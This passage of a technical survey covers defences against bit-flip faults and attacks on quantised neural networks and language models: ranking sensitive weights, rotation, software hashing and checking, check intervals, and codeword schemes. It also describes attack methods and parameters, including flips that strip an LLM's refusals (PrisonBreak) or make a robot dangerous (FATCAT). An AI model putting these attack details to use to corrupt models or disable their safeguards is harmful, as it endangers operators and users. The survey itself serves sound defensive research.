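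*Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) describes an early selective scheme that used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, to select important bits to protect with an error-correcting code. The scheme sought the best tradeoff between storage for check bits and the network's accuracy after correction. It was designed for noise that builds up in memory, so the bits it chose may not be the ones an attacker would target. Rahaman and colleagues instead sort layers by a single score. This is much faster, but because they score each layer separately, they can miss damage that occurs only when several layers are corrupted together.

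### How concentrated the damage is

Selective protection makes sense only if a small part of the model accounts for most of the damage. Rahaman and colleagues scored every weight of the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 by predicted damage and found the top 1% in 14 layers that together hold 24.8% of the weights. Their code covers whole layers, so protecting the top 1% means covering about 25 times as many weights. Schemes that cannot protect weights individually therefore lose much of the saving from selective protection.

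With those 14 layers protected and 6% of bits flipped, accuracy stayed at 95.0%, compared with 15.0% without protection. This doesn't prove that protecting a quarter of the model is enough, because the main tests flipped bits only in those layers. A separate test is more informative because it also corrupted the layers that store the check bits. With 19% of the weights protected, accuracy was 93.9% when 6% of bits flipped and 89.3% when 12% did. Without protection, it was about 10% in both cases, no better than guessing. The lower-ranked layers of this network therefore seem to tolerate many random flips.

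Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found concentrated damage by flipping bits at random rather than searching for vulnerable ones. In each of 500 trials, they flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits of the INT8 weights in OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights. They then measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a sample text. Most trials hardly changed the perplexity, but in 26 of them it rose above 100, the threshold for catastrophic failure, and in the worst case it reached 6,442. When the researchers replayed the flips from representative failures one at a time, they found single flips that could reproduce a collapse.

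The failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. Suppose *N* bits can each cause a catastrophe alone, and every bit flips with probability 0.0003. The chance that a trial hits at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^*N*. Setting this equal to 26/500, or 5.2%, gives *N* ≈ 180, out of hundreds of millions of bits. The number is smaller if some failures needed several flips together. Protecting 180 bits would add very little overhead, but the estimate counts only bits that are catastrophic alone. An attacker who can make ten or twenty flips has many more combinations to choose from.

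The single flips that Liu and Chen traced all affected weights on the same input channel of one layer. Activations on that channel reached about 6, while those on neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A layer multiplies each weight by the activation on its channel, so an error of Δ*w* shifts the output by Δ*w* times the activation. The same flip therefore shifts the output about 30 times as much on this channel as on an ordinary one. This supports including the activation norm in a score. It also suggests that every weight on such a channel deserves protection, whatever its size.

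### Making the weights less sensitive

Liu and Chen spread the influence of the extreme channels over many others, so that there are fewer critical weights to protect. A layer computes *XW*, where *X* holds the activations and *W* the weights. They choose a rotation matrix *Q*, whose product with its transpose *Q*ᵀ is the identity, and compute (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) instead, which gives the same result apart from rounding.

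The rotation works by mixing channels in pairs. A pair with values (*a*, 0) becomes (*a*/√2, *a*/√2), which spreads the large value evenly across both channels. Each further round doubles the number of channels that share the value, so after ten rounds an activation of 6 is spread over 1,024 channels and contributes only about 0.19 to each. Any flipped weight is then multiplied by an activation of ordinary size. To save time, the method applies the most rounds to the most sensitive channels, which it finds by running the model on 128 passages of ordinary text, and fewer to the others. The method changes the weights once, before deployment, but the model must rotate the activations for every input.

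Liu and Chen repeated the random-fault test with 1,000 trials on each of four models. Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials, and the other three models failed in 0.1% or 0.2%. With the rotation, no trial failed, and the highest perplexity on any model was 15.5.

They also attacked eight models with progressive bit search, running a new search on the weights of each defended version. The undefended models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M crossed that threshold at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six stayed below it throughout the 100-flip test. QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers designed to make quantisation more accurate, did about as well against random faults and on five of the eight models under attack. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rotating at all, with the sensitivity ranking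 adding some protection on the three smallest models.

The rotation adds less than 0.6% to storage. On an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, the model takes 5.2% to 14.1% longer to read a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% longer to generate each further word or word fragment. Liu and Chen also report that an attacker who knows the defence would have to change thousands of bits to recreate one of the original single-bit failures. But an attacker would have no reason to recreate that failure if a new search found an easier one. The 100-flip tests are better evidence on this point, but the attacker in those tests did not know the details of the rotation.

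Rotation doesn't repair flipped bits, so they stay in the model and can accumulate. It covers only the INT8 weights, not the normalisation values, the scale factors or the table that converts words into numbers. It can still be useful alongside an error-correcting code, because it reduces the harm from flips that the code misses. However, it probably makes selective protection less worthwhile, because ranking weights by importance helps less once the extreme channels are gone.

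### What the rankings miss

Rahaman and colleagues show that protection can fail completely when a poor score is used to choose which layers to protect. They tested Qwen2-0.5B, a small LLM, against ten sign flips chosen by AttentionBreaker, an attack that combines gradients with weight magnitudes. All ten flips fell in one small attention matrix in the second layer. Ranking the layers by total weight magnitude never selected this matrix, even with 40% of the model protected, and the model collapsed as if it had no defence. Ranking by gradient times weight selected it with 10% of the model protected, and the error-correcting code then repaired all ten flips.

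| Model | Score | Coverage | Flips in protected layers | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | weight magnitude | 40% | 0 of 10 | 25.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | gradient times weight | 10% | 10 of 10 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | gradient times weight | 10% | 0 of 10 | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | gradient times weight | 20% | 0 of 10 | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | gradient times weight | 30% | 10 of 10 | 71.0% |

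Ranking layers by total magnitude fails here largely because the total grows with the number of weights in a layer. With about 39% of Qwen2-0.5B protected, ranking by magnitude led to protecting 32 large layers, while ranking by gradient led to protecting 118 small ones.

The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct are more worrying because the better score failed too. The attack again targeted one matrix in the second layer, which holds less than 1% of the model's weights, but the ranking placed so many other layers ahead of it that protection had to reach 30% to include it. Guo and colleagues had also found many of the critical bits of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B in a single second-layer matrix. A defender who tested flips in each matrix might have found this one sooner than by following the ranking.

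The test also favoured the gradient score, because the defender and the attacker had almost the same information. Rahaman and colleagues computed the score from four MMLU prompts, and their version of AttentionBreaker used a batch of four MMLU prompts to choose its flips. An attacker with different data or a different loss might choose weights that the defender ranked lower.

Bit flips outside the protected layers can be enough to ruin an image classifier. With 10% of the weights protected, between 76% and 100% of the flips from progressive bit search landed in protected layers. On ImageNet, the error-correcting code repaired every flip in ResNet-18's protected layers, but accuracy still fell from 76.1% to 75.4% after 100 flips, 50.6% after 250 and 1.5% after 500 because of flips in the other 90% of the weights.

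Scores that consider only quantised weights leave out the small sets of numbers that quantised models keep at higher precision. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) tested six image and audio classifiers that store their biases, the numbers that a layer adds to its outputs, as 32-bit integers. They flipped one random bit at a time and recorded the squared change in the model's raw output scores. The average change for a typical set of biases was between 65 and 12,000 times as large as for a typical set of INT8 weights. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, compared with no loss for the median flip in a quantised weight. Four LLMs showed the same pattern.

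The high-precision numbers make up only 0.2% to 9.7% of the stored bits in these classifiers, so a defender should probably protect all of them, without ranking them, before protecting any quantised weights.

A high rank also does not guarantee that a flip is harmful. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped the top 64 bits from each of five rankings, one bit at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips for each ranking raised perplexity to 100 or more.

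| Ranking | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 62 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 4 | 37 |
| Weight magnitude times activation norm | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| DNL (no real data) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL (no real data) | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Progressive bit search looks weak on Llama 2 partly because it chooses each flip to add to the damage from earlier ones, so a later flip may do little on its own. The ranking that worked best on Llama 2 and Mistral found no damaging bits on Gemma 2, where only progressive bit search found any. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a score tested on one model family will work on another. The test also measures only wasted protection, so it cannot reveal damaging bits that all five rankings missed.

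The results for Llama 2 7B suggest that the quantisation method also matters. Wang and colleagues found 61 bits in the model that each raised perplexity to 1,000 or more when flipped. If the version that Liu and Chen tested had contained that many, about 18 of their 1,000 random trials should have failed, but only one did. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used one scale factor for each matrix, while Liu and Chen used a separate one for each output channel. The largest weight in a group sets its scale factor, so when a whole matrix shares one factor, a single large weight makes every sign flip in the matrix change the affected weight by more. Using more scale factors per matrix may reduce the number of critical bits with little overhead.

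### Fine-tuning and reuse

Companies often fine-tune a public model on their own data or build it into a larger system, which changes the weights. If the vulnerable locations stay the same, a defender can reuse one ranking for many versions of the model. An attacker could likewise find the locations in the public version and target them in a private one.

Almalky and colleagues argue that the locations of critical weights depend on the underlying model, not the task. Their score selected nearly the same weights with each of four public datasets. Flips chosen using one of these datasets, ARC-Easy, also ruined performance on other question sets and on plain text. In the text tests on INT8 models, at most 16 flips were enough. They also claim that these locations remain critical after fine-tuning, but these experiments changed only the data and left the weights unchanged.

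Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on changed weights. They tested vision-language models, which developers build by connecting an LLM to an image processor and training the combination further. They flipped bits at the same positions they had found in the original LLM, without searching again. For Llama 2 7B, 61 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits had raised perplexity to 1,000 or more in the LLM, and 63 did so in each of three vision-language models based on it. All 64 cut accuracy on questions about images by at least half. Further training had clearly changed these models, since their perplexity before any flip was about 13, compared with 8.4 for the original. The damage from Mistral's bits carried over similarly.

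Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six classifiers that store weights as high-precision numbers, flipping up to four bits in each of 50 rounds. Four classifiers fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two dropped from over 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%. Fine-tuning changes the weights' values but not their storage format or the size of these sets of weights, so the same sets remain vulnerable.

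A defender can therefore start from a ranking of the public model's weights, though recomputing it after fine-tuning is sensible. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who knows which public model they came from may already know which weights to target.

### The attacker's aim

Any score based on loss or accuracy assumes that the attacker wants to worsen that measure. An attacker with a different aim may target different weights. In Rahaman and colleagues' tests, progressive bit search overloaded the error-correcting code in the early layers of ResNet-18. T-BFA, an attack that makes a classifier mistake one chosen class for another, put 97% of its flips in the final layer. That layer is small, so a defender can always include it in the protected set. When Rahaman and colleagues protected the 14 top-ranked layers, T-BFA's success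 rate on ResNet-18 fell from 95.3% to 4.5%.

LLMs have no equally obvious layer to protect. Almalky and colleagues made models favour answer C on multiple-choice questions by picking, from their general ranking, the candidates that pushed answers towards C. Two bit flips were enough in Llama 2 7B. Protecting the top of that ranking would have blocked both flips, but only because the researchers searched only that list.

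Wang and colleagues also found flips that would rate as minor on an accuracy-based score. At least 14 of the 64 bit flips from progressive bit search made Llama 2 7B give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

A defender can compute gradients for several losses, such as one for general accuracy and another for how readily the model complies with harmful requests, and protect the top weights from each ranking. Each added loss increases the number of protected weights, but by less when the rankings overlap. This doesn't work for an attack that plants one false answer, as TFL does, because every pairing of a question with a false answer has its own loss, and the defender cannot know which pairing the attacker will choose. If the defender instead protects the high-precision numbers and the top bit planes of every weight, there is no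 need to guess, but the protection has to cover the whole model.

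## Checking and repairing weights in software

Software can check a model's weights on machines without ECC, and it can find damage that hardware ECC has missed or wrongly repaired. The operator decides how much of the model to check and how often. The main weakness of software checks is that they usually run at intervals, rather than on every read as in ECC memory, so a flipped bit can affect the model's answers until the next check.

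### The procedure

1. Take a trusted copy of the model, in the exact format that will go into service, and compute its check data. This can be the check bits of an error-correcting code or a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Quantising or fine-tuning the model afterwards changes the bits, so the operator must then compute the check data again.
2. Store the check data away from the weights, preferably where an attacker cannot write.
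3. Check the weights after loading them, and again at intervals during service.
4. If a check fails, repair the weights with the code or reload the damaged part from the trusted copy. Then repeat the check.
5. Record the time, the location of the error and the time of the last successful check. Any answer given since that check may have come from a damaged model.

The check must read the copy of the weights that the model uses. On a server with a separate graphics card, the weights are loaded from a file through main memory into the card's own memory. A correct hash of the file doesn't show that the copy on the card is intact. *FATCAT* (2026) describes a physical attack in which a single pulse during start-up can make a robot behave dangerously until someone shuts it down. Checking only the file before start-up would miss this attack.

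If the check runs on the CPU, the server has to copy the weights back from the GPU. A check on the GPU avoids the copying but takes GPU time away from serving requests. Either way, the check may read a clean copy from a small on-chip cache while the copy in main memory is damaged, or the reverse. Reading a model of several gigabytes replaces most of what the cache holds, but a check of one small matrix may need to clear the cache first.

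*BridgeHammer* (2026) tests a check on machines whose CPU and integrated GPU share memory, so both can read the weights in place. Just before the GPU starts work, the software computes a SHA-256 hash of the weights, a standard cryptographic fingerprint, and stops the request if the hash doesn't match the expected value. This took 206 milliseconds for the 24.3 MiB of weights in ResNet-50. The time grows in proportion to the model's size, so an 8 GB language model would take about a minute. A server processor would be faster, but hashing the whole model before every answer would still be slow.

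Servers also keep data computed from the weights, such as a language model's *KV cache*, which holds intermediate results for text already processed. Requests that begin with the same text can share these results. A bit flip in the cache can corrupt answers even when every weight is correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposes hashing each cache block when it is stored and checking the hash at every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it. This repair uses the model's weights, so it works only if they are intact.

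### Storage

A language model with 8 billion INT8 weights takes up 8 GB. SEC-DED has an overhead of 12.5%, so it adds 1 GB of check bits to protect the whole model, or 10 MB to protect only the top 1% of the weights. Checksums and hashes, which only detect errors, need much less space.

| Check data for an 8 GB model | Whole model | Top 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED, 8 bits per 64 | 1 GB | 10 MB | repairs one flip per codeword, detects two |
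| Each weight as a 12-bit codeword | 4 GB | 40 MB | detects up to two flips per weight |
| 2-bit checksum per 512 weights | 3.9 MB | 39 KB | detects most sign flips |
| SHA-256 hash per 1 MB block | 256 KB | 2.6 KB | detects practically any change |
| Second copy of the weights | 8 GB | 80 MB | restores any damage |

The figures for the top 1% don't include the storage needed to record which weights are protected. If the 80 million weights are scattered through the model, listing their positions at 33 bits each takes 330 MB, 33 times as much as the SEC-DED check bits for those weights. Even a perfectly compressed list would take about 80 MB if the positions were random. Using one bit per weight to mark whether it is protected would take 1 GB, as much as the check bits for the whole model.

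Protecting entire rows or matrices removes the need for a list of selected weights, but it also covers weights that the ranking did not select. In ResNet-18, the layers containing the top 1% held about a quarter of all weights. Protecting a quarter of an 8 GB model would require 250 MB of check bits, compared with 10 MB for the top 1% alone.

Protecting only part of the model can therefore save a useful amount of storage with a repair code. The hashes for the entire model fit in 256 KB, so hashing only part of it saves hardly any storage, and the reason to do so is to save time.

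### Repairing or reloading

SEC-DED can repair a weight quickly in place, without a second copy, but three flips in a codeword can cause a miscorrection, just as in hardware. A hash detects any number of wrong bits but does not locate them, so the server reloads the data to repair them all. With one hash per block, it reloads only 1 MB instead of 8 GB. The software can also combine the two methods by repairing a block with SEC-DED, checking the result against the stored hash, and reloading the block if they differ.

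Early schemes used much simpler checksums to save time. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, add up the INT8 weights in a group and keep two bits of the sum *M*:

*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2 and *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2

Flipping a sign bit changes *M* by 128, which always changes *S*_B. Two sign flips in the same direction change *M* by 256, which leaves *S*_B unchanged but changes *S*_A. Two sign flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the check does not detect them. To make such pairs hard to find, RADAR builds each group from weights that lie far apart and uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract.

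On ResNet-18, with groups of 512 weights, Li and colleagues' checksum caught about 96% of the flips made by progressive bit search. In a simulation, it lengthened inference by 1.8%, compared with 9.7% for a cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum. It is less reliable at catching flips in lower bits, although on the smaller ResNet-20, an attacker limited to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 sign-bit flips. Li and colleagues suggest adding a third checksum bit to catch such flips.

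RADAR sets all the weights in a damaged group to zero instead of reloading them, since most are small anyway. Ten flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the flagged groups brought it back to 60.7%, still about nine percentage points below the original. With groups of 128 weights, accuracy recovered to 66.3%, but the checksums took four times as much storage. Zeroing may do more harm in language models, where a few channels have very large values, so reloading is safer if a clean copy is available.

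Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, reduce the work by checking only the most sensitive layers. They rank weights by the square of gradient times weight, and score each layer by the average of its top five. For each chosen layer, they compute a one-byte Pearson hash. Starting from a fixed value *h*, the software combines *h* with the next weight *x* by exclusive-or, looks up the result in a table *T* that holds the numbers 0 to 255 in shuffled order, and uses the number found there as the new *h*:

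*h* ← *T*[*h* ⊕ *x*]

*T* never gives the same output for different inputs, so changing a single weight always changes the final hash. If two or more weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the hash will still match.

Checking one to five layers detected every attack on six image classifiers and took at most 1.8 milliseconds per inference. But the attacks were ordinary progressive bit searches, which usually hit at least one sensitive layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers the software checks, yet they did not test an attack that flips bits only in the other layers, which the software would not detect.

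### Measured overheads on language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects changed weights by checking the language model's own output. Before deployment, it runs a fixed test text through the model and saves the last layer's output. Later, it runs the same text again and checks that the output matches exactly. A changed weight usually alters the output, because later layers pass the error on. The check also covers faults in caches and arithmetic, which a hash of the stored weights would miss.

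They flipped single bits at random, 500,000 times per model, and measured how much time the check added on an A100 when it ran after every request. The model wrote up to 200 *tokens* (words or word fragments) per answer. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| Model and format | Flips detected, 200-token test | Added time | Flips detected, 1,000-token test | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
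| Llama 3.2 1B, FP32 | 96.6% | 7.7% | 98.9% | 28.9% |
| Phi 4 mini, INT8 | 99.8% | 1.4% | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BF16 | 93.6% | 4.0% | 98.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 91.1% | 1.0% | 97.7% | 3.5% |
| QwQ 30B, FP8 | 95.7% | 2.8% | 97.5% | 9.2% |

According to the abstract, the check detects more than 94% of single flips, but with the 200-token test, the detection rate was lower for five of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and did not meaningfully change perplexity. On Llama 3.2 3B, the check also caught every tested version of PrisonBreak and of another attack that removes refusals, with between 5 and 25 flips. This is encouraging because a check for exact changes in the output does not depend on the attacker's goal.

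Still, running the test text can only reveal damage to weights the model uses to process it. A language model has a table with one row of numbers for each token, and a flip in a row cannot affect the result if that row's token is missing from the test text. An attacker could alter such a row to change the model's response to one particular word. Hashing the table separately would detect such changes. The exact comparison also requires the calculation to give identical results every time, so the operator may need a new reference output after changing the GPU or its software.

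To repair weights, LM-Fix stores extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. After clearing the cache, it finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a reference, narrows the search to specific rows and columns, and solves a set of linear equations for the original weights. It treats the bits of each weight as an integer to avoid rounding errors. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times as fast as reloading the entire model. The speedup would be smaller compared with reloading only the damaged block.

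These appear to be the only published overheads for a software check on language models of this size. No one seems to have published timings for a conventional SEC-DED code running in software on a language model, so anyone considering one has to measure its overhead.

### Storing weights as codewords

A checksum leaves each weight in its usual form, so flipping one bit still produces a different valid weight. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with a longer codeword, storing 4-bit weights in 7 to 9 bits and 8-bit weights in 12 to 14 bits. The codes have a minimum distance of three or four, so one or two flips in a codeword never produce another valid weight, and the decoder can report an error.

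The scheme assigns codewords so that the changes attackers usually make need the most bit flips. In ordinary 4-bit form, 5 is 0101, and flipping the sign bit gives 1101, which is −3. In the 7-bit code, 5 is 0101110 and −3 is 1010001. These differ in every position, so the same change takes seven flips instead of one.

Velčický and colleagues ran three families of attack on unprotected image classifiers, noted which weights changed, and counted how many bit flips the same changes would require if the weights were stored as codewords. For progressive bit search on an 8-bit ResNet-20, 12-bit codewords raised the average number of flips from 19 to 223. Across the 8-bit tests, the number of flips rose by a factor of 7.5 to 13.

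These margins apply to an attacker who still makes exactly the same changes to the weights. An attacker who knows the code could choose changes that need fewer flips. In the 7-bit code, −8 is 1111111, so changing 5 to −8 takes three flips, compared with seven for changing it to −3, and moves the weight further. The code guarantees only its minimum distance, which is three or four flips for each altered weight. A new search could also find an attack that alters fewer weights.

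Even the guaranteed margin helps against Rowhammer, because the attacker needs three weak cells within the same 12 bits, each able to flip in the required direction. But DeepNcode's storage overhead is 50% to 75% for 8-bit weights, compared with 12.5% for SEC-DED. Decoding before every inference also increased the running time of a small 4-bit ResNet-20 by about 37%. DeepNcode may suit a few small, vulnerable sets of weights better than an entire language model.

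### Checking the multiplication

*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho et al., 2026) builds the redundancy into the values of the weights instead of adding bits. A layer multiplies its weight matrix *H* by an input *x* to produce the output *y* = *Hx*. If the last row of *H* is minus the sum of the other rows, every column of *H* sums to zero, and so do the entries of *y* for any input.

For example, a matrix with the rows (2, −1), (1, 3) and (−3, −2) turns the input (4, 5) into the outputs 3, 19 and −22, which add up to zero. If the weight 3 becomes −1, the second output falls from 19 to −1 and the sum becomes −20. An arithmetic fault that changed 19 to −1 would give the same sum, but a hash of the stored weights could not detect it because every weight would be intact.

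The general rule uses a vector *a* for which *a*ᵀ*H* = 0, so that *a*ᵀ*y* = *a*ᵀ*Hx* = 0. The check needs only one addition per output, far less work than the multiplication, and it tests the weights as they are used. If a single weight is wrong, the sum is off by the error times the input on that channel. The check misses the error only if that input is zero, in which case the error doesn't affect the output.

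To repair weights, the method adds further constraints. It chooses matrices *B*ⱼ and adjusts *H* slightly before deployment so that multiplying the matching entries of *B*ⱼ and *H* and adding up the products gives zero. After a failed check, it looks for an error matrix *E* that satisfies

*a*ᵀ(*H̃* − *E*) = 0 and ⟨*B*ⱼ, *H̃* − *E*⟩ = 0 for every *j*,

where *H̃* is the damaged matrix. Many matrices satisfy these equations, so the method uses linear programming to choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This tends to find the true error if only a few weights are wrong. Subtracting *E* restores the weights, and comparing the corrected result with the original output reveals any arithmetic fault.

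Lu and colleagues tested the method on the output layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier. After repair, accuracy stayed stable with up to 210 of the layer's 5,120 weights corrupted. The method adds no weights to the model, but its 1,012 constraint equations remove about a fifth of the layer's degrees of freedom. In this small layer, the constraints hardly affected accuracy.

The errors in these tests were random, and the paper gives no timings and no results for language models. An attacker could defeat the simple sum by raising one weight and lowering another in the same column by the same amount. Keeping the vector *a* secret and less regular would make that harder. The method also suits INT8 poorly, because the sum of hundreds of 8-bit weights usually doesn't fit in 8 bits. With floating-point numbers, the check must tolerate rounding differences, so it can miss small errors.

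### Choosing the interval

If an attacker flips a bit just after a check, the model uses the damaged weight until the next check. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks can still be safe because Rowhammer is slow. They cite about 30 hours per memory bank to find an effective flip with GPUHammer, and days to profile ECC memory.

Newer attacks are faster, though. Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000 with ECC on. Attackers spend most of their time finding weak cells, which they can do in their own memory before touching the model. Once the model lies on a suitable cell, a flip can take a fraction of a second. The interval between checks should therefore be shorter than the time an attacker needs for the final step, excluding preparation.

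If an attacker needs *n* flips and can make *v* per second, the time from the first flip to the last is (*n* − 1)/*v* seconds. A check that repairs every error within that time prevents the attacker from accumulating enough flips. The time the check takes counts towards this interval.

Velčický and colleagues estimate that the easiest average attack on their encoded 4-bit models would take more than 11 seconds, and suggest decoding the weights every few seconds. They assume 36 flips at 0.31 per second, which would actually take almost two minutes. The 11-second figure comes from multiplying the two numbers instead of dividing them. The rate is also a poor guide because it comes from RAMBleed, an attack that uses Rowhammer to read secret bits. Lin and colleagues' attack produced about one flip per second on the A5000, although most would miss the intended weights. An operator should base the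 decoding interval on the fastest flip rate known for the hardware and leave a generous margin.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin several language models in simulation, and periodic checks cannot prevent such an attack, however short the interval between checks. The interval does determine how many bad answers go out. If a service gives 20 answers per second and checks once a minute, an attack at a random moment affects about 600 answers on average and up to 1,200. The service can avoid sending bad answers by holding each answer until the next check succeeds. LM-Fix does this by checking after the model has written an answer and before the user receives it.

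A typical language model reads almost all its weights once to generate each token, so a check that reads the whole model moves about as much data as generating one more token. This fits LM-Fix's results with a one-token test, which added 0.3% to 0.7% overhead to answers of up to 200 tokens. If a model generates 50 tokens per second for a single user, checking it once a second would add at least about 2% overhead, plus the time needed to calculate a strong hash if the check uses one.

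FATCAT suggests reducing the load by checking only the matrices most responsible for refusals, or by running checks when the model is idle. The first option carries the risks of any selective protection. With the second, an attacker could postpone the checks by keeping the service busy, so the operator should also set a maximum time between checks.

Checking weights as the model reads them nearly closes the gap between checking and use. RADAR does this when weights move from main memory into the cache. *SILK* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware that checks data as it streams into an accelerator, using *message authentication codes*, which are hashes that require a secret key. SILK added 0.41% to the running time of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. Operators cannot add such hardware to existing cards.

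### Protecting the checker

An attacker who can reach the weights may also be able to reach the check data, the program that uses it and the clean copy. How much this matters depends on the scheme. Velčický and colleagues point out that an attacker can break RADAR with one additional fault in the checksum. Hiding a change from SHA-256 would require flipping about 128 particular bits of the stored hash, which is hardly practical with Rowhammer. SEC-DED treats a flipped check bit like any other error in the codeword, and the decoder can repair it.

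An attacker who can write to memory normally can alter the weights and compute a new hash or new check bits to match. A message authentication code prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Li and colleagues, like Javaheripi and Koushanfar, assume that the check data sits in on-chip memory beyond the attacker's reach. Javaheripi and Koushanfar add that less than 5 KB of check data would be a hard target for Rowhammer even in main memory.

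The checking program is vulnerable too, since one altered instruction could make every check succeed. Velčický and colleagues assume that the decoder sits in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. This assumption is reasonable for a small embedded device, but a server normally runs programs from the same type of memory that holds its data. An operator can test the checker regularly by giving it a deliberately damaged block and confirming that it raises an alarm.

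Reloading a clean copy of the weights from disk may not repair them, because operating systems keep recently read files in main memory, where an attacker may already have damaged the copy. The software should therefore check the reloaded weights before using them, with a hash or key that the attacker cannot change, such as one kept in an enclave.

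## Hiding the check bits inside the weights

An ordinary SEC-DED code for a whole model needs extra memory equal to an eighth of the model's size. *Embedded codes* avoid this by storing the check bits in bits that the weights can spare. Saving memory matters most on small devices, where the model may fill the memory, but an embedded code could also serve as a second layer behind a server's hardware ECC. The weights lose some precision, however, which limits how much of the model the code can cover.

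### Spare bits in small weights

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) found a spare bit in most weights of INT8 image classifiers. In the nine networks examined, more than 99.7% of the weights lay between −64 and 63. A number in that range needs only seven bits, so in 8-bit form its two highest bits are always the same. For example, +5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011. The second-highest bit can therefore hold a check bit, and the decoder can restore the original by copying the highest bit.

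Eight neighbouring weights take up 64 bits. Seven of them give up one bit each for a check bit and the eighth keeps all its bits, which leaves 7 × 7 + 8 = 57 data bits and seven check bits, exactly the number a SEC-DED code of that length needs. The (64,57) code corrects one flip and detects two in every eight weights, as the usual code does with eight additional bits.

The scheme fails if a large weight sits in one of the first seven places of a group, and large weights are scattered almost evenly across the places. Guan and colleagues therefore retrain the network. After each batch of training data, they clip the weights in the first seven places of each group to between −64 and 63. The accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small classifier, fell from 57.0% to 11.5% after the first round of training and clipping. SqueezeNet took about four passes through the training data to recover, and the larger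 VGG16 took 20.

With one bit in 1,000 flipped at random, ResNet-18 lost 73% of its accuracy without protection, 2.8% with an ordinary SEC-DED code and 3.0% with the embedded one. (These must be relative losses, since the network's accuracy was only 69.1% to begin with.)

This scheme requires retraining, which makes it unattractive for large language models. It also works best when a whole layer shares one scale factor. With a separate factor for each output channel, every channel has at least one weight at the edge of the range, so more large weights would have to be clipped.

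### Stronger embedded codes

Other schemes avoid retraining or tolerate more errors. *Weight nulling*, which Guan and colleagues trace to a 2017 study, sets a weight to zero when a check finds an error in it. It needs no retraining, but it works only when errors are rare. If each 8-bit weight contains a single parity bit and 6% of all bits flip, the scheme zeroes about a third of the weights and misses double flips in another 7%.

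Value-aware parity, from 2022, repairs weights without retraining. In *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, Lee and Yang report that networks using it kept their accuracy at bit-error rates 122.5 times as high as those tolerated with weight nulling and 15.1 times as high as those tolerated with in-place ECC.

E3-CODE (2026) extended this to higher error rates. Rahaman and colleagues compare it with earlier schemes and with their own, SANAI. Two of the team also worked on E3-CODE. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under bursts of errors. E3-CODE-H is the strongest version of E3-CODE.

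| Scheme | No errors | 3% of bits flipped | 6% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 76.1% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Value-aware parity | 76.1% | 75.1% | 65.1% |
| E3-CODE | 76.1% | 75.8% | 70.0% |
| E3-CODE-H | 76.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| SANAI | 82.8% | 81.6% | 80.5% |

SANAI started from a more accurate version of the network, so it is fairer to compare the share of accuracy each scheme keeps. At the 6% rate, E3-CODE-H kept an average of 94% and SANAI kept 97% across eight combinations of network and dataset. Even this small lead is uncertain, because the figures for the other schemes come from the E3-CODE paper, while Rahaman and colleagues flipped bits only in the layers that SANAI protects, which hold a fifth of the weights.

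These error rates are also far above anything Rowhammer has produced. The highest density reported in GPUThor, about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, is a bit-error rate of 0.0044%. Rates of several percent are more relevant to chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy. Against an attacker, a code's ability to repair a few well-placed flips matters more.

### How SANAI encodes a model

SANAI ranks the layers by sensitivity and protects only the top three to five bit planes of the most sensitive ones. It stores the check bits in the remaining layers, called *carriers*.

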